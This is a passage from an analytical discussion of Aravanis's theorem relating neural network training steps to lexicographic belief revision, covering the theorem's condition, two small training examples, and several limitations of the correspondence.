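Aravanis proves that a single pair of such operations can describe every step of training if the steps meet a condition on how the accepted sets change. In effect, the output for any given input may change at most once during training. He says training often follows this pattern but isn't guaranteed to. He gives two examples. In one, a network learns whether at least two of its three inputs are 1. It starts by answering 1 to all eight combinations and corrects the four wrong answers in three steps. In the other, a network learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its accuracy on 30 training images rises from 43% to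 97%. Checking the condition fully would require following the output for all $2^{100}$ possible images of that size.

The correspondence is also loose. Aravanis constructs the propositions that the agent revises by and gives up from the network's answers before and after each step, rather than using the training examples themselves. One therefore has to know the result of a step before describing it as a revision, and can't use the theorem to predict what a network will learn from a new example.

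The theorem also does not single out lexicographic revision. The proof requires that the agent adopt the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence and keep the order of the worlds that don't. Minimal revision does both, so the same proof would work for it, yet the two rules differ greatly in whether they lead to the truth. The theorem therefore shows that one can redescribe some training runs as belief revision, but it gives no reason to think that trained networks share lexicographic revision's ability to learn. It also concerns how training changes a network, whereas the experiments with prompts concern how a trained model responds to evidence while its weights stay fixed.
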